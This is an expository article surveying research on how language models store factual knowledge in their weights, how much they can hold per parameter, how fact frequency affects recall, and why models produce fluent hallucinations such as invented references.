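# Can a language model tell which facts it has stored and which it is reconstructing?

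## What it means for a fact to survive in a model's weights

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. For each token in an enormous body of training text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable given the text before it. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine.

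Facts get into a model's weights during training because they help it predict text. For example, given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model that has learned only general patterns of English will spread its probability over many cities. A model that puts most of its probability on "Honolulu" will predict better on texts about Obama's birth, so training on each such text shifts the weights slightly toward that answer.

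Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute followed from any other, so the model could get them right only by storing them. The researchers tested the model on phrasings that had not appeared in each person's training biographies, to rule out rote repetition of a sentence. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its performance then stalled, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it began to link particular people to their attributes.

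At the same point, the model began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. A good predictor would have fallen back on the overall frequencies for an unfamiliar name. This model did not, although it was less confident on average than it was about people it had seen. The setting is artificial and the model is tiny by current standards, but the result shows that the training that stores facts about some people can also produce fluent inventions about others.

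### The blurry JPEG

Zucchet and colleagues describe learning as a lossy compression algorithm. Compression is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if some of the information is permanently lost, as with a JPEG photograph. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang popularized the comparison in an essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). It begins with a German construction company that used a Xerox photocopier to copy a floor plan of three rooms measuring 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking patches of an image only once, and it had treated the three labels as similar enough. The wrong labels were printed sharply, without the smudging that would have warned a reader.

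Chiang then asks the reader to imagine compressing the text of the web to fit on a server with one per cent of the space it needs. The program can't keep the exact words, so it stores statistical regularities and answers questions with the gist. On this view, hallucinations (fluent, plausible but false statements of fact) are compression artifacts like the false room sizes, and a reader can catch them only by checking the originals.

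Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) that training keeps the information in the text that helps with prediction and discards the rest. They estimated how much the internal representations of OLMo2, a 7-billion-parameter model, reveal about the preceding text and the text that follows. Early in training, the representations gained information. Later, they lost information about the preceding text and moved slowly towards the theoretical limit, where a representation keeps only what helps with prediction. These estimates are averages over the whole model, so they support the general claim but don't show which facts were lost.

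An older link between language models and compression is easy to confuse with this one. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that a model's training loss is the average number of bits a matching compressor would need to store the text exactly, so better prediction means smaller files. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tested large models as compressors and found that they work very well if the size of the models themselves isn't counted. This compression is lossless because the compressed file stores a correction wherever the model's prediction was off, which allows the original text to be recovered exactly. When a chatbot answers a question, it has the weights but not those corrections.

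The JPEG comparison is right on the main point, that the output stays sharp where information has been lost. It fails in at least two ways, and both matter for whether a model can tell what it has stored.

A JPEG needs a separate program, a decoder, to turn it back into an image, and the decoder contains nothing about that particular picture. In a language model, the same weights hold the facts and do the computing. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example with the basketball player Michael Jordan. As the model processes the name, it combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into an internal marker for the person, and weights leading out of that marker then add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". In the simplest case, one such link is a single number. It has no effect until the name appears, and then retrieving the fact and computing the next token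 are the same operation.

Weights also can't be checked for damage the way a file can. A checksum can reveal that an archive is corrupted, and a technician can compare a JPEG's size with that of the original, but weights come with no index of their contents and no record of what training discarded. Chiang suggested retiring his comparison of models to JPEGs if models come to write text good enough to train their successors. But that would test the output as a whole, and a model could pass while missing many individual facts, such as people's birthplaces.

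The losses are also uneven, unlike those in a uniformly blurred picture. Chiang points out that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out arithmetic and store a calculator, which can reproduce every sum in the file and compute any number of others. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separate such reusable rules from what they call atomic facts, such as birthdays, which no rule determines. With 365 candidate dates and one right answer, a model either keeps information about that person's birthday or guesses. The difficulty of telling stored answers from invented ones arises mostly with atomic facts.

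### How a model recalls a fact

To look for a difference between a stored fact and an invention, one needs some idea of what happens between question and answer. A model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied open model). The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer adds two updates to it:

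$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, in which many small units, called heads, work in parallel to copy information from earlier tokens. Information moves between tokens only through attention. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

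Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how a fact travels through this machinery. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, restate the account with the Obama sentence:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of "Barack Obama", the hidden state fills up with attributes of the man.
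2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model must produce its answer.
3. Upper layers extract the attribute that the sentence calls for, and "Honolulu" comes out on top.

The last two steps are less distinct in the original account. Geva and colleagues found that information from the rest of the sentence ("was born in the city of") reaches the final token first. Attention heads then use that information to query the enriched subject, so they both select the answer and fetch it.

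"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The paper also translates the subject's hidden state into words from the model's vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". At its peak, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject came from Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top word. That answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the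 upper layers were selecting it over many higher-ranked words.

Later work broadly supports this account but complicates the details. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early MLP blocks in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can produce a given fact about it. Usually several layers were necessary, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases a different and deeper set of layers could do the same job, though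 it is unclear whether models ever use these backup routes in normal operation. If a fact such as Obama's birthplace is spread across layers like this, an inspector could not check whether it is intact by looking in one place.

A more serious limit for this question is that Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Their account describes successful recall, but not what the same mechanism does with a name the weights store nothing about.

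### Stored, partly stored and missing

We need a definition of "stored" that does not require locating the fact in the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) propose a behavioural one in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact, or the same passage ending in a direct question, and collect eight answers. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right in either format. Similarly, a fact is stored if the weights contain enough information to reproduce it in at least one suitable context.

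Recalling a fact, as distinct from storing it, means producing it in answer to a question. A model may complete a passage about the band Oasis with the name of the club where they first played, the Boardwalk, and still fail when someone asks which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model passes on four questions, two in each direction. Their test of storage can err. A model may pass it with a lucky guess, although they tried to pick facts that nobody could guess, or fail it because a stored fact needs a different cue.

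A fact can also be partly stored. Suppose the people in some training text were born in 256 cities in equal numbers, so that identifying one person's birthplace takes 8 bits of information. If the weights narrow it down to four equally likely cities, they carry 6 of the 8 bits, and a model that has to name one city will be right a quarter of the time. If the weights carry none of the 8 bits, the fact is missing, and the model can do no better than match the overall frequencies. Zucchet and colleagues' model stalled at this level before it learned about individuals.

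When a fact is missing or only partly stored, the model can still reconstruct an answer from general patterns. Cheang and colleagues give the example of "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about any Brenda Johnston may complete with "Portland". The completed sentence is as fluent as the one about Honolulu.

A reconstructed answer can still be true. If a model guesses that Brenda Johnston comes from Portland, some Brenda Johnston may well come from there. Hallucinations can also come from stored information, not only from gaps in it. Beckmann notes that the links a model forms in training can be wrong, and a model can also use a correct link to answer the wrong question, as when it gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

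### Tools for looking inside

Much of the evidence on whether a model's internals encode the difference between stored and reconstructed facts comes from a few methods. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the model's hidden states, such as whether its next answer will be correct. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

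Researchers usually score probes and other detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score depends heavily on which cases the researchers contrast, so a high score for separating world-famous people from made-up names may be weak evidence of how well the detector handles harder comparisons.

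Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for every direction it uses. These directions are called latents, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment. Researchers can then search the dictionary for latents that respond to familiar names, for example.

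Steering tests for cause and effect. The experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction $d$ to the hidden state while the model is running,

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

and watches what changes in the output. If adding a direction makes the model decline questions it would otherwise answer, then that direction can influence the decision, which no probe could have shown. The push has to be moderate, though. Ferrando and colleagues used additions about twice as large as the hidden state itself, and compared them with random latents at the same strength to make sure that any large shove would not have done the same.

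### Four questions in one

The question of whether a model can tell its stored facts from its reconstructions combines several questions, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

- **Does the model recognise the subject?** Its hidden states may differ between "Barack Obama" and "Brenda Johnston". But recognition attaches to the person, and the weights may hold a great deal about someone and still lack the birthplace.
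- **Is it recalling anything about the subject?** "Portland" may owe nothing to the name Brenda Johnston and everything to the kind of word that tends to follow "born in the city of".
- **Is what it recalls true?** A strong association with the subject can drive a wrong answer as well as a right one.
- **Can it say so?** A signal that only a researcher's probe can read does nothing for the person asking. For that person the signal has to reach the text, as a fair statement of confidence or as a refusal to answer.

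## How many facts the weights can hold

One model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this mismatch. Much of the text repeats itself or follows patterns that a model can learn once, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many facts get lost. To work that out, we need to know how much information a fact contains and how much a parameter can hold.

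Researchers measure both in bits. Picking one option out of $n$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 n$ bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short counting argument for an upper limit. If each of $W$ parameters takes up $b$ bits, the weights have at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. With $F$ facts and $V$ possible answers to each, there are $V^F$ ways the facts could turn out. A model that could learn any of them needs a different setting for each, so

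$$bW \ge F \log_2 V.$$

An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, whatever the training method. Experiments are needed to measure how close real training comes to this limit.

Researchers measure what a trained model holds by the probability it gives to the right answer. If that probability is $p$, identifying the answer would take another $-\log_2 p$ bits. For example, if a person is equally likely to have been born in any of 200 cities, the birthplace carries 7.6 bits of information. If the model gives the right city a probability of one half, 1 bit is missing and the weights supply the other 6.6. Researchers have to add up the bits over many people, because a model that predicts Chicago for everyone will score well on the few who were born there.

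### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this kind of count to biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. All of these are random except the place of work, which is determined by the employer. The researchers wrote each attribute using one of 50 sentence templates and shuffled the sentences, so the same biography text almost never appeared twice in training.

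Together with a random pronoun, the attributes come to 47.6 bits per person. A model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li add up both kinds of information and divide by the number of parameters $P$:

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average losses on names and on attributes are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The formula excludes its loss on the rest of the wording. For a model that has learned everything about a million people, the formula gives 7.3 bits for each person's name and 47.6 bits for their attributes, about 55 million bits in all.

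The models were variants of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures (appearances of each fact in the training data), peak storage was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model went above 2.3. Models that needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter to hold their whole data set got nearly everything right, so about 30 million parameters would be enough for the million people. Depth and width made little difference. With only 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

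Even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, although at 100 exposures they fell behind by a factor of more than 1.5. This is slightly at odds with the account in which early MLP blocks supply most of what a model recalls about a subject. But an ordinary model may still store most of its facts in MLPs, even if attention layers can store them when there are no MLPs.

A count of bits could include information that no question would retrieve. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li briefly trained their models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models answered these questions nearly as well as they completed biographies. Only models right at the limit of their capacity did worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

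At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that those texts contain 20.5 billion words, so this is true only if the texts average less than 0.7 bits of new knowledge per word. The model would also need to see every fact 1,000 times in training, and most facts on the web appear much less often than that.

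Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits after training to reduce the memory it needs, shows roughly how densely the weights store facts. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, so these models used about a quarter of the theoretical limit for 8-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A model can stay fluent after losing knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define.

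Low-quality training data reduced capacity more. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that a model could learn almost nothing about any of them. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Filler that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity. Putting a special token before every useful biography, like the domain name on a Wikipedia page, cut the loss to a factor of 2. How much of a fact a model keeps therefore depends on the rest of its training data as well as on the model's size.

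### The higher figure from random text

Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random sequences instead of facts or sentences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model that can encode one in fewer than 704 bits must have stored something about that sequence. As the number of sequences grew, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

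Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reached 3.95 bits with the same method on another small model, so the figure replicates. This is compatible with the 2 bits of Allen-Zhu and Li because the experiments count different things. The random-sequence experiments count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes in biographies. Their model must also learn English sentence templates and connect each person to an attribute however the sentence is worded.

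The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, enough to go through a set of 16,000 sequences about 128,000 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained on each biography 1,000 times. Morris and colleagues say the lower capacity figure was estimated via quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from their models' losses and quantized the models only afterwards. Neither paper varies these differences one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

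Estimates vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the test to random labels and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. All these figures measure what training achieved, and a better training method might store more. The safest estimate seems to be a few bits per parameter at most, and less for facts that a model has seen only a hundred times.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text, where a model can save space by learning general patterns. Once the data outgrew a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text it had never seen. With enough data and no duplicates, it completed passages from its training set word for word about as often as unseen ones, so a correct completion was no evidence that it had stored the passage. They estimate that current large models train on so much text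 that one cannot tell from the loss on an average passage whether it was in the training data.

For models of commercial size, the evidence is less direct. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 factual questions ranging from the well known to the very obscure. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count ($R^2 = 0.91$). Newer models did not detectably outperform older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per parameter has improved quickly. We would expect this if better training can't make arbitrary facts take up much less room. However, the relationship is too loose to give storage capacity in bits, since an estimate of a model's size from its score can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

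Li also looked at mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total size predicted their knowledge better than the number of parameters in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar on a small scale, where models that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

### When part of a fact survives

Capacity in bits doesn't translate directly into a number of correct answers. In the invented biographies, a birth date is a combination of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. That makes 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits. Suppose the weights keep 8 of those bits. The number of dates still possible is

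$$\frac{67{,}200}{2^8} \approx 260.$$

A model that has lost half the information about a date can still rule out more than 99% of all dates. But 260 dates remain, so if someone asks for the exact one, the model has to guess and will be right about 0.4% of the time.

A model that keeps only about 8 bits of a birth date might keep the year, which takes 7.6 bits, and make up the day and month. Or it might keep the day and month, which take 8.4 bits, and make up the year. Either way, it produces a complete date with nothing to mark the invented part. Whether the model "has" the fact also depends on the question, since a model that has kept only the year will pass a test on the year and fail one on the birthday.

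Tan and colleagues measured this kind of partial storage in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train on top of a frozen model. They planted random eight-digit numbers, each carrying 26.4 bits, in the training data and made three passes over it. On average, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. That is roughly like narrowing 90 million candidates down to 4 million, then 180, then 6. A test that accepted only exact answers would miss most of this progress, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives that as a reason for counting bits.

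Something similar happens with facts about the real world. In May 2024, Li asked GPT-4o about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. The model had stored the fact that the contest existed, but it generated false names for the challenges.

### Facts never seen and facts squeezed out

A wrong answer can thus come from a fact that was never in the training data or from one that was there and didn't fit. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two in what they call a coverage-compression model. Imagine $N$ questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers, and no pattern connecting them. Training reveals the answers to $M$ of the questions, and the learner has $B$ bits in which to keep them. It then has to answer a question drawn at random from all $N$. Let $c = M/N$ be the share of questions that training answered, and $r = B/M$ the number of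 bits available for each of those answers. The learner's error rate is at least

$$c\,\delta^{*}(r) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The second term covers the questions that training never answered, where the learner can only guess. The first covers the ones it did answer. The function $\delta^{*}(r)$ is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with $r$ bits per fact. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much one must store to keep errors below a given level. To hold the share of wrong answers down to $D$, a learner needs at least

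$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h_2(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

bits per fact, where $h_2(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$.

The formula starts from $\log_2 K$, the number of bits needed for perfect recall, and subtracts the bits a learner saves by tolerating errors. The middle term, $h_2(D)$, is what it saves by not recording which of its answers are wrong. The last term is what it saves by not storing, for each wrong answer, which of the other $K-1$ answers is right.

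With 1,000 possible answers, perfect recall takes 9.97 bits per fact. Suppose that only 5 bits per fact are available. Trying $D = 0.4$ gives

$$9.97 - 0.97 - 3.99 \approx 5.0,$$

so the learner must get about 40% of the facts wrong, although it saw every one of them in training. If there are 10,000 questions and training answered 6,000, the squeezed-out facts add 24 percentage points to the overall error rate and the unseen ones add 40.

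A simpler learner could store half the facts in full and guess the rest, and would be wrong about 50% of the time. The ideal code is wrong ten percentage points less often, but it can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because a record of which answers are right would also take up memory.

This minimum error rate is far lower than the rate in the birth-date example. By the same formula, a learner with 8 bits per 16-bit date must get at least about 44% of the dates wrong, whereas one that keeps half of the information about every date gets more than 99% wrong. The error rate therefore depends heavily on how a model allocates its bits, which the bound doesn't specify.

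Experiments suggest that models are selective about which facts they store. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of their attributes when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, because training uses limited capacity where it reduces the loss most, which can mean leaving out a whole class of facts. Facts below such a threshold are missing altogether rather than stored imprecisely.

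Training can be selective about which facts it stores and still use the space poorly. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) report in *Cram Less to Fit More* that models recall fewer facts than their capacity allows whenever the training data holds more information than fits, and that the shortfall grows when some facts are much more frequent than others. Their remedy is to cut facts from the training data so that the model learns the remaining ones properly.

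### Injecting facts until recall fails

Wang and colleagues looked for the two kinds of error in real models. They invented entities, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained LoRA adapters on sentences that stated the pairing. With ten possible answers, guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The rank of an adapter sets its number of parameters, so they used rank as a rough stand-in for memory. For Qwen3-8B, the error rates on facts from the training data were:

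| Facts injected | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Recall collapsed as the number of facts grew, though larger adapters could hold more facts before this happened. Error rates rose in the same way in three other models at rank 16. Wang and colleagues also tested one of these, a version of DeepSeek-R1, on entities from outside the training data, and its error rate on those stayed near 90% however many facts it was trained on. With 2,048 facts, that model got 5.2% of direct questions wrong and 19.6% of paraphrased ones. When every ten questions depended on a single fact, error at the heaviest load fell from 86.6% to 56.3%, which is consistent with a model storing a fact once and deriving several answers from it.

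The adapters were probably not full. The 28,672 digits come to about 95,000 bits. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 80 million bits, more than 800 times as much. However, Wang and colleagues attached their adapters only to attention layers, which may have reduced their capacity considerably. On a small Qwen model, Tan and colleagues found that attention adapters stored less than a quarter as much per parameter as MLP adapters of about the same size.

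Short training is a more likely cause of the failures than a lack of space. Each fact appeared only 16 to 20 times, compared with the 1,000 exposures behind the figure of 2 bits per parameter. Wang and colleagues also warn against equating adapter rank with the bit budget in their theorem. Their tests show that a model can fail on facts it was trained on, and that these failures can be distinguished from failures on facts it never saw, but not that the model had run out of space.

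## How often a fact must be seen to be remembered

When researchers plant invented facts in training data, they decide how often each one appears. In ordinary web text, some facts appear far more often than others. Barack Obama's birthplace may appear in many thousands of documents and a local councillor's in only one. Researchers call rare facts long-tail facts, because they form a long, low tail on a chart of facts ranked by frequency.

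### Counting documents and page views

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", that means a document that mentions both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they ran software that recognises the names of people, places and works over 2.1 terabytes of training text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

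A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 relevant documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore give a model only three or four exposures to the fact itself.

Unlike language models, human annotators who could read background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly failed on them too.

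When a model's training data is secret, only its developer can count the documents that mention a fact. As a substitute for that count, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got about 15% right, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and a version of GPT-3 19%.

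Some of those correct answers are probably guesses. Models can often guess a country from how a name looks, and they tend to answer "red" when a question asks for a colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and showed no trend with popularity, as we would expect if the models were reconstructing the answers. The scores are also a poor measure of storage, since models often store rare facts that they fail to recall.

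Both groups doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Mallen and colleagues found that increasing model size mainly helped with questions about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that good accuracy on rare questions might take a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than the largest model they tested.

The name used for an entity also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, on questions that used different names for the same entity. Accuracy rose with how often the entity and the particular name appeared in training, but the entity's overall frequency was the stronger predictor.

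### Recall over the course of training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of one open model, OLMo-7B, from successive stages of its training. They asked each copy for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages, and counted the training documents in which each fact's subject and answer appear together. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of recalling it was 0.93. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

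The pattern appeared early in training. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 after 125 billion. The model recalled about 80% of the facts in English after 209 billion tokens and improved little over the remaining seven eighths of its training.

A correlation this high describes averages over many facts of similar frequency, and it is a much weaker guide to any single fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the best cut-off in each language and predicted that the model would recall the facts above it. For English the cut-off was 108 documents, and the predictions were right 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate. Of the roughly 200 wrong predictions, only 7 were for facts below the cut-off that the model recalled. The rest were for facts above the cut-off that it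 failed to recall.

In Catalan the best rule was right only 63% of the time, and most of its mistakes were on rare facts that the model recalled. Liu and colleagues trace many of these cases to English text, where the same fact was common. A count in one language can therefore miss most of a model's exposure to a fact.

### Invented references

References to academic papers make a good test because a model can get each part of a reference right or wrong separately. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 records by hand. The prompt told the model to leave blank any field it was unsure about. The extended version of the study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that 15 records were completely correct, 68 described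 a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist.

Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details appear in training data. For papers that exist, the similarity between the record the model generated and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count ($r = 0.75$). The fitted curve had its midpoint at roughly 100 citations. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word.

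Only 15 of the 100 records were free of errors, although half had more than 818 citations. One record with the right title and first author but false co-authors, journal and page numbers scored 0.798 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at the lowest citation counts, but it needed far more citations to get journals, volumes and page numbers right. Niimi describes publication years as essentially unlearned. This is the kind of partial storage that bit counts measure, and here one can see which parts of the record are missing.

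Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ran a much larger test, with 38 models, 24 topics and about 8,900 references. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real paper and how relevant that paper was. For 16 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19).$$

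Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of academic works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Together, $P$ and $S$ explain 60% of the variation in quality. By this formula, having about 1,600 times as much literature on a topic has the same effect as making the model ten times larger. This probably understates the value of repetition, since a larger literature also contains more papers to remember. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but its verdicts matched those of human raters 94% of the time, and it never passed an invented reference as real.

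Larger models recalled papers that were less well known. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right or nearly right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. A paper with 806 citations is still well known. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the test whose size is public, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues' fit implies that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic.

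At the other extreme, eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith on all 24 topics. These models had retained little more than the format of a reference and a few common names and titles.

### When a more common fact gets in the way

GPT-4.1 sometimes merged two papers with similar titles and authors even when both had many citations, so rarity can't explain these errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that how often a fact appears relative to competing facts also matters.

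They consider two sets of statements that share most of their wording. One of their examples pairs "Happy New Year" with "Happy Groundhog Day". If the first is far more common, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", as if the distinguishing word were not there. Let $m$ be the number of training examples of the common statement and $n$ the number of the rarer one, so that $P = m/n$ is their relative popularity. Zhang and colleagues measure the error as

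$$R = \frac{\text{probability of the common ending after the rarer prompt}}{\text{probability of the common ending after its own prompt}}.$$

They trained models from scratch on artificial token sequences, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The error followed a logarithmic law,

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount to $R$. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Zhang and colleagues used their fitted laws to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions were off by 8% on average, relative to the actual rates.

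The error also rose with the length of the shared wording and, unlike errors in references, with the size of the model. The rise with model size suggests that a shortage of space is not the cause. Zhang and colleagues also developed a way of generating text that gives extra weight to the neglected words. It raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on one of their tests from 20.8% to 46.8% without retraining, so at least some of the information needed for the right answer was available to the model.

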